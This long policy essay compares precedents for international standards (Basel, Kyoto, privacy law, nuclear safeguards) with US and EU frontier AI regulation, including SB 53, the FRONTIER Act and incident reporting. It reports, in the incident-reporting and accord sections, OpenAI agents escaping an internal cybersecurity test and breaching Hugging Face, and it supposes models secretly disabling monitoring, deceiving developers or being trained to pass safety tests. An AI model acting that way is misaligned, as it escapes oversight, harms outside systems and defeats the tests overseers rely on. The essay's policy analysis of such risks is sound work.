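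Talks among a dozen countries' supervisors in Basel made slow progress, so the United States and Britain reached their own agreement on bank capital in January 1987. Foreign banks needed to operate in New York and London, and they had reason to expect that the two governments would apply the new standard to them there. Japan soon agreed, in return for rules that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The full group adopted the Basel Accord in July 1988, seven years after the United States set its first minimum capital requirements.

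The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. For example, a bank with $100 million in company loans, weighted at 100%, and $100 million in home mortgages, weighted at 50%, had risk-weighted assets of $150 million and needed $12 million of capital.

Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that Congress mainly wanted to shift the cost of its own regulation onto foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. Others think Congress was sincerely responding to the danger of a banking collapse. Both motives were probably present. The accord did raise capital, and a Basel Committee study found that the average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But banks also learned to move risks where the formula did not count them, and in 2008 governments had to rescue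 banks that had met the minimum. AI developers could similarly train models to pass a safety test without making them safer.

In the Basel Accord, bank supervisors agreed on a minimum capital ratio and applied it with legal powers they already had. The accord was not a treaty and did not need the Senate's consent. CAISI has no comparable powers over AI developers, so Congress would have to give some agency that authority before American officials could copy this method.

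### Kyoto, where the domestic rule was missing

The United States had no national limit on greenhouse gases when it negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. That July the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period".

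The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 even though it exempted developing countries, including China and India. The administration never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In Putnam's terms, the negotiators had knowingly agreed to something outside the American win-set.

A domestic climate law before Kyoto would have been very hard to pass, for the same reasons that kept the Senate from accepting the treaty. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, and American companies fiercely opposed limits. One influential estimate put Kyoto's likely cost to the United States at $325 billion, many times the expected cost of the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein thinks perceived costs and benefits explain most of the difference between the two agreements. When the *Environmental Law Reporter* republished his article in 2008, the environmental lawyer Daniel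 Magraw replied that the comparison understates how different the two problems are.

The Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries a much easier timetable. Its insistence on equal treatment in 1997 therefore seems to have depended on how much an agreement would cost the United States. Senators would probably accept an AI agreement that gave China more time to set up incident reporting, but not one that let Chinese developers advance while American ones slowed down.

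### Data privacy, where Europe led

National rules also came first in data privacy, but they were European. Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and other European countries followed. Some of their regulators could block transfers of personal data abroad. In 1989 the French authority would not let Fiat send employee records from France to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company promised to protect them. Such disputes helped persuade European governments to adopt a common directive in 1995, which restricted transfers to any country without adequate protection. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and kept that restriction.

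The United States has laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical and credit records, but no general federal privacy law. More than 160 countries now have general privacy laws, many of them modelled on Europe's. American companies had to adapt to these laws, and the US government has negotiated three arrangements to keep data flowing from Europe. The European Union's highest court struck down the first two.

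This supports the claim that standards start as national rules but contradicts the claim that they need an American push. However, a privacy law can protect a country's own residents even if other countries have none. An AI standard that covered Europe but not American and Chinese developers would protect Europeans far less, because a dangerous model can cause harm in Europe without being sold there.

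### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts and inspections used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Governments negotiated them without an American domestic rule to copy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Their study is one of 43 reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), all of which draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

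The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 with a more modest role, promoting civilian nuclear power and inspecting facilities to check that they stayed civilian. The United States did act alone in attaching conditions and inspections to the nuclear material and equipment it supplied. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which made inspections general, depended on the two superpowers agreeing that they did not want more countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think this agreement became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and they doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely before the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

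The safeguards have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Member states then approved a model agreement that gave the agency wider rights of access in countries that chose to accept it.

### The conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

The table compares the three American successes with Kyoto and with frontier AI.

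| Condition | CFCs | Bribery | Bank capital | Kyoto | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No | Fairly few large banks | No | Yes, for now |
| Available substitutes | Yes, by the late 1980s | No | No | Few in 1997 | None for faster progress |
| Firms want a level field | Yes, from 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | Some do |
| Cheap verification | Fairly | No | Fairly | Fairly, for fossil fuels | Not yet |
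| Penalties for outsiders | Trade limits | Prosecution of foreign firms | Access to New York and London | None | Possible |

All three successes had firms that wanted their rivals bound and some way to penalise outsiders, while Kyoto had neither. Substitutes and easy verification were less essential, since the bribery convention was reached without them, though it took the longest. Four cases are too few to settle the matter. They are also famous partly because they ended in agreements, whereas an American rule that no other country copied leaves no treaty for scholars to study.

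The most important developers of frontier AI are a handful of American and Chinese companies, so an agreement between their two governments would cover more of the problem than any two governments could have covered at Kyoto. This could change, because training methods spread and a model that needs a very large data centre today may need a much smaller one later. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can also run it elsewhere, whereas a CFC plant was hard to hide and impossible to copy.

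Whether AI developers need a substitute depends on the standard. A developer that has to report incidents or submit to tests can keep selling the same product, so it hardly needs one. A rule that slows development delays the next, more capable model, for which there is no substitute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to alternative technologies and a clear scientific consensus, and notes that AI moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition. AI's equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals would be a way to make models safer with little loss of performance. The company that found it might lobby hard to make it compulsory.

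Some AI companies want their competitors to face the same rules. OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements and compatible rules abroad, and Anthropic has proposed stricter ones. Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 that the company could not give way in the competition. German businessmen said roughly the same about bribery. But the article also reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia think such regulation would burden newer developers and serve the established ones. European officials had a similar suspicion in the 1980s, speculating that American producers had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs. The ozone layer benefited whatever the producers' motives were. A company can support a good rule out of self-interest, but its support is not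 evidence that the rule is good.

Verification is the condition that AI is furthest from meeting. Bank supervisors could read accounts that auditors had already checked, and most CFCs came from a limited number of chemical plants. Hatz cites several studies that stress how hard it is to monitor software that changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Mauricio Baker, in another study she reviews, argues that verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods in advance.

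The United States and its allies could penalize countries that stay outside an agreement, because they control much of the supply of advanced chips and could also limit access to their best models. This would put pressure on most countries. It would work less well on China, because the United States already restricts China's chip purchases and so cannot threaten to start. The United States could offer to relax those restrictions, but that would be an incentive, more like the Montreal Protocol's fund than its trade limits.

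The ozone hole also gave governments a measurable sign of danger that they could all see, and AI has produced nothing so clear. All three successful agreements would have come far too late to address Amodei's worst fear for AI agents, which lay 6 to 12 months ahead. The Basel Accord, the quickest, took seven years, and the other two took nine and twenty.

### Altman's three models

Sam Altman has drawn on several of these precedents. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, he said the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI, as Outlook India reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, Lehane told reporters that such a body could include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum to set standards for AI, citing global aviation safety rules, international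 financial standards and the IAEA as models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

Aviation is a good comparison for the everyday side of AI safety. Countries agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, which grew out of a conference that the United States hosted in Chicago in 1944. Each government then certifies its own airlines and aircraft. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether foreign regulators meet the international standards, and it stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls short. The comparison is imperfect because regulators could correct aviation rules after investigators recovered the wreckage of a crash and found its cause, and no single crash threatened the whole world. Countries also gain no military advantage from unsafe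 airliners. Even so, the Soviet Union did not join the organisation until 1970.

Financial standards are a better guide to how a small group of countries might start. The Basel Accord began with two governments that controlled the most important markets, and it needed no treaty. But bank supervisors could agree on a capital ratio, and AI has no accepted equivalent. The original group also left out China, which joined the Basel Committee only in 2009. If an AI agreement took two decades to include China, it would lack one of the two most important countries during that time.

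The IAEA appeals to Altman because rivals created it during the Cold War. Critics usually object that inspectors can examine an enrichment plant but cannot see inside a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only the finished model is intangible, since developing it takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. That reply is fair for the largest training runs, but less so for what developers do with a model afterwards.

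A more serious problem is that the agency's compulsory safeguards apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. An AI agency modelled on it would inspect countries without frontier developers and largely exempt the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through separate treaties, beginning in 1972, and in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles they agreed to admit each other's inspectors. An agreement that covered American and Chinese laboratories would resemble that treaty more than the IAEA.

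## How the United States is making its own standards

As of December 2026, no federal law sets safety requirements specifically for frontier AI. California has a law in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements while Congress considers several competing bills.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must also explain how they protect their models from theft. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a company that keeps to undemanding limits complies, while one that breaks its own stricter limits does not.

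Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law lets developers design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and gives officials ways to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, because regulating too early may entrench mistakes and waiting too long may leave people unprotected. A year after SB 53 passed, California still had to make basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

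| Law | In force from | Who has the main duties | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
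| **Illinois, SB 315** | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

A company that operates in all three states will in practice follow the strictest rule on each point. If it learned on 1 March 2027 that one of its models had escaped its control, it would have to tell New York by 4 March, 12 days before California's deadline of 16 March. New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

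### Reverse federalism

These laws are the starting point for Lehane's "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns matching state laws into a national one. In its June 2026 plan for a federal framework, OpenAI argued that California, New York and Illinois had already reached a "meaningful consensus". The common elements it listed include risk evaluations, published frameworks, audits, incident reports, security for model files and protection for whistleblowers. Under the plan, once Congress adopted these elements, the federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

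This approach gives Congress existing text to start from, and companies already know how to comply with most of it. But the three state laws provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, and that New York revised its act before it took effect to bring it closer to California's. The similarity of the laws shows that legislators found the approach acceptable. But two of the laws have not yet applied to anyone, and it is too early to tell whether the approach makes models safer.

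The most advanced federal bill closely follows the state laws. It defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and an annual audit like the one in Illinois.

### The executive order and the White House accord

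In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. According to Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp, it set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. An executive order directs the government's own staff, and the next president can revoke it. It can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has given the executive branch that power.

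The reviews may be less voluntary in practice. Officials have already restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may put pressure on developers to submit their models.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

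1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

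Large companies already organise their financial accounts in much this way. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules written by an outside body, and AI auditors have nothing comparable. The layers set out who should check whom, but they do not specify a common test, a result that should stop a release or a penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. They also give no government agency a part in the checking. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps.

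The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Events on the day of the signing showed why self-policing is hard. Basu noted that the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's fourth layer would bring such warnings to independent directors. That could help if managers were withholding them from the board, but less so if the directors shared the managers' priorities.

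### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. In July they turned its section on the largest developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (2026), H.R. 9925 (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and the Energy and Commerce Committee had not yet acted on it.

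The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning. Regulators could raise this threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Companies' duties increase with their size:

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
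| **Frontier developer** | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large frontier developer** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and have an annual audit |
| **Very large frontier developer** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also have a licensed organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

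In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a company does what it promised in its framework. For the largest companies, an assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, also judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. SB 53 doesn't require this assessment, so it is the bill's main addition to California's approach.

The assessor must report at least every six months, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The assessor then has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate, and by day 30 the developer must send the government the result and publish a summary.

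Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill does not specify how to make this comparison. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. An assessor who multiplied the probability by the damage would get an expected loss of $50 billion and find the safeguards adequate, even though many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster intolerable. A more cautious assessor might give extra weight to the worst outcomes and reach the opposite conclusion. The under secretary who would license the assessors could reduce such disagreements by setting common methods.

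Failing the assessment would not by itself keep a model off the market. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing to hire an assessor, withholding information or missing a report, but not for inadequate safeguards themselves. The under secretary might close part of this gap by making rules on when corrective action is required.

The government could stop a model only in an emergency. If the secretary of commerce found that a model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

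The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if the danger was too urgent. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it expired, the secretary could issue a 90-day final order, renewable on fresh findings. A company that asked for a hearing on the last possible day could face about 135 days of restrictions before any renewal.

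No court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also limit the executive branch by making the emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as the Institute for Law & AI complains they have done. But one political appointee could issue the orders without the agreement of the department's AI security chief.

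### Where the other proposals differ

Senators are negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks involve John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

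OpenAI's plan would also make testing compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could only advise, but the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The public would therefore know if a company released a model against CAISI's advice, which might damage the company's reputation or strengthen a later lawsuit against it.

In November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. His plan would also let the government block risky training, whereas Anthropic's aviation-style proposal of June covered only the deployment of finished models. Power over training matters because a model may be dangerous inside the company long before customers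 can use it, for example if it breaks out of its test environment or speeds up work on a successor.

| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | Who can stop a model | State laws on the same risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Licensed private organisations | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Displaced without a time limit |
| **Senate draft** | Still disputed | Government, with the extent disputed | Displaced |
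| **OpenAI's plan** | CAISI and certified assessors | Only the developer | Displaced |
| **Amodei's principles** | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Government, including during training | Mostly remain, with federal law as a minimum |

The proposals all apply to a small number of developers and involve some outside scrutiny of a company's work. They differ mostly in what happens when reviewers find a serious problem.

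Congress has little time left to choose. Bills it has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026). Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them decide when the Senate takes up a bill. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

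### The dispute over preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty different state laws would be hard to follow and that catastrophic risk is a national matter. In a statement, Representative Jay Obernolte's office promised developers "a single, clear national standard". Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state protections with weaker ones or with nothing.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would not have replaced state rules with federal ones. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) has proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, but Congress has not enacted it.

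The Great American AI Act would limit preemption to three years to make it more acceptable, and combine it with new federal duties, including audits of the leading developers twice a year. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Labour unions and consumer advocates still opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

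The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law but has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. They could still pass laws to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could sue developers under the federal law and ask to receive incident reports, so states would lose more of their power to write rules than to enforce them.

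The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and that last phrase could cause years of litigation. A company would probably argue that every duty in California's SB 53 is new compared with federal law. California could reply that SB 53's duties are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026. The sponsors' promise of a single standard supports the company's reading, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

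The bill also has no section protecting whistleblowers, although SB 53 has one and OpenAI's plan calls for one. State protections for employees may well survive, since they fall outside the three areas. But workers in states without such protections would get none from the federal law, and employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own framework.

A federal minimum that lets states go further, as Amodei prefers, would meet most of the opponents' concerns. But companies would lose much of the certainty that makes them support a federal law, because any large state could still add requirements. A compromise might override state laws only where a federal rule applies. State laws would then apply if Congress repealed the rule or an agency failed to write it.

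### CAISI's capacity and legal basis

A national testing requirement needs an agency that can carry it out, and OpenAI's proposals suggest that CAISI is not yet equipped to do so. The company wants Congress to establish CAISI permanently by law, fund its evaluations, let it hire specialists quickly at competitive salaries and give it access to classified computers. CAISI has worked through voluntary agreements, so a company can decline to take part. A future commerce secretary could also reorganise the agency.

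OpenAI's proposal would set a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would stop a slow agency from holding up useful products, but it would also let Congress defeat the requirement by underfunding CAISI. Models might then reach the market untested while the law still appeared to require a test. The law could instead give CAISI one extension for models that showed warning signs in early tests.

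Under the FRONTIER Act, which does not mention CAISI, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license private assessors. This could draw on more expertise than the government can hire, but it would first require assessors who understand frontier models and do not depend on the industry for their income. Most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. The sponsors seem to expect a shortage, because the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether there are enough assessors and how independent they are.

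The timetable is also slow. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have to hire an assessor within a year after the government licensed the first assessor able to take a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and officials took all the time allowed, the assessments might not become compulsory until early 2029. Other parts would start sooner, including annual audits of large developers, which would begin within a year of enactment.

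Klobuchar wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Her position would give CAISI or a similar body a larger role than the House bill does. Private assessors could handle routine reviews of a company's procedures, but even with a licence they would not normally have access to classified information on biological weapons or foreign hacking groups. A government laboratory therefore has an advantage in testing for those risks.

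### Fear of losing to China

On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive." Amodei, who wants much stricter rules, also thinks that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

Fear of China is a much stronger argument against Amodei's speed limits than against audits and incident reports, but it can delay all of these measures when they are in the same bill. As an argument against compulsory testing before release, its strength is somewhere in between, because testing could delay releases if the agency had too few staff. OpenAI's deadline is designed to prevent that delay.

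A dangerous American model could also help China. If Chinese agents stole a leading model's files, China would gain much of the model's value without paying to develop it. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they protect those files and to report any unauthorised access, so members of Congress who are mainly worried about China have reason to support that part of the bill.

### Regulatory capture

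Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or an agency comes to serve the companies it was meant to control. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks made an accusation of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan. The concern is that established companies would ask for rules that are too expensive for newcomers.

OpenAI replies that a safety law should cover only the most capable systems and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, similarly says that the bill leaves startups alone. The bill's size limits support both claims. A company that has spent $200 million on AI would not need an audit, and the heaviest duties would fall on the companies that Sacks suspects of wanting protection. A company that has spent $1 billion would need a framework and an audit, but these would cost little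 compared with what it spends on computing.

The charge is stronger against speed limits. If every company had to slow down, the leaders might stay ahead longer than they would in open competition. The effect would depend on the design, because a limit that applied only to the most capable models would let others catch up. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Even if this is true, legislators cannot safely assume that every company covered by a law will do the same.

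Karpf and other critics of the companies worry about capture for another reason. They think the companies would keep too much control over their own supervision. Karpf, for example, objects that no government penalties back up embedded evaluators. These critics want public authorities to have more power over the companies, whereas Sacks praised an accord that leaves the companies to supervise themselves.

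Some features of the current proposals justify this second worry. Under the state laws, companies write their own frameworks. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would also choose and pay their own assessors, as they do their accountants. The bill requires assessors to show that they are independent of the industry, forbids payments that depend on their findings, and allows the government to revoke an assessor's licence for missing serious faults. An assessor might still be reluctant to offend one of its very few possible clients. A government office could reduce this problem by assigning assessors to developers and collecting the fees itself.

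The bill would also protect assessors from most lawsuits over disasters involving the models they examined. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would take on the work, since one accident could bankrupt them. But under the bill, an assessor that was only careless would risk little more than losing its licence.

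People also move easily between the companies and the institutions that study them. One contributor to Ziosi and colleagues' report on how to carry out SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, another went to the California office that receives the state's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. The field has few experts and California needs some of them, so disclosure rules and waiting periods before officials can join a developer are probably more useful than a ban on hiring from the industry.

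### What a foreign negotiator would find

The United States has no single AI safety standard that other countries, such as Britain or Japan, could match. The president and the leading companies signed the White House accord, but it is about a page long and nobody can enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is detailed enough to copy but is not law. California's SB 53 is detailed and in force, but the Constitution forbids the state to make treaties, and Congress could override the law at any time.

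The state laws and the main federal proposals still share a common core. They all call for the largest developers to assess severe risks and explain their safeguards, and most also include incident reports and outside audits. A foreign government that adopted these requirements could be fairly confident that American companies could meet them, because California already requires much of this.

The United States has no position on when a government should stop a model, so an official would have none to match. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order, and Amodei would let the government step in during training. An American diplomat could describe these options to a foreign counterpart but could not promise that Congress would adopt any of them.

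## How a national standard reaches other countries

A national standard can spread without a treaty. Companies may follow it wherever they sell, and other legislatures may copy it. An international committee may write it into a technical document. Government laboratories may agree on a common test, and a regulator may accept the tests or approvals of a foreign counterpart. These routes suit different kinds of rule. The duty to report serious incidents is a good example to trace through them, because California and the European Union both impose it but in different terms.

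### The same duty in California and Europe

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, describes how they should report them.

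| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The most advanced models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations |
| **What counts** | Death or injury from stolen or altered model files or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | A model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
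| **First report** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Contents** | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Also the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response |
| **Follow-up** | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

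A company can obey both texts, since neither forbids what the other requires, but each covers some things the other does not. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days under the Code to tell the AI Office, and would probably not have to report it to California. If a model in ordinary use secretly disabled its developer's monitoring but did no damage, California might require a report, while the Code has no deadline that clearly applies.

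An incident in July 2026 tested both texts. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the breach came from its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test.

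SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's "rogue" AI agent, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

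The incident was reportable in Europe, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be reportable. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives one reason. The relevant duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

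### Access to a large market

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) described how EU rules spread abroad without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Companies change a product to sell it in Europe, then often sell the same version everywhere. Foreign governments may later pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already meet the EU rules lobby for them.

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California limited car exhaust more strictly than other states, and carmakers had to meet its limits to sell there. German manufacturers that already built cleaner cars for California had less to fear from strict limits in Europe, and some supported those limits.

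Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions for this kind of influence:

1. The jurisdiction has a large consumer market.
2. Its institutions have the capacity to write and enforce rules.
3. It has the political will to make the rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, unlike capital.
5. Companies find it better to follow one rule everywhere than to divide their production between markets.

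The European Union meets the first three conditions for frontier AI, although its capacity is limited. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected Europe, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can question these American companies because they sell in Europe.

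The United States has a large enough market but does not meet the third condition. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because American law was unlikely to be stricter than Europe's. Four years later, that is still true of federal law. In Bradford's account, the stricter regulator prevails, so an American rule would spread through the market only where it is stricter than the European one.

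Frontier AI fits the fourth condition less well than cars do. Users stay where they are, but a developer can choose not to serve them. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence for the versions that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

The fifth condition depends on what a separate version costs. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in sales outside the regulated market by following a rule worldwide. If a separate version for that market cost $200 million, the developer would do better to follow the rule everywhere. If it could comply by adding a $5 million filter for users in that market, it would make two versions.

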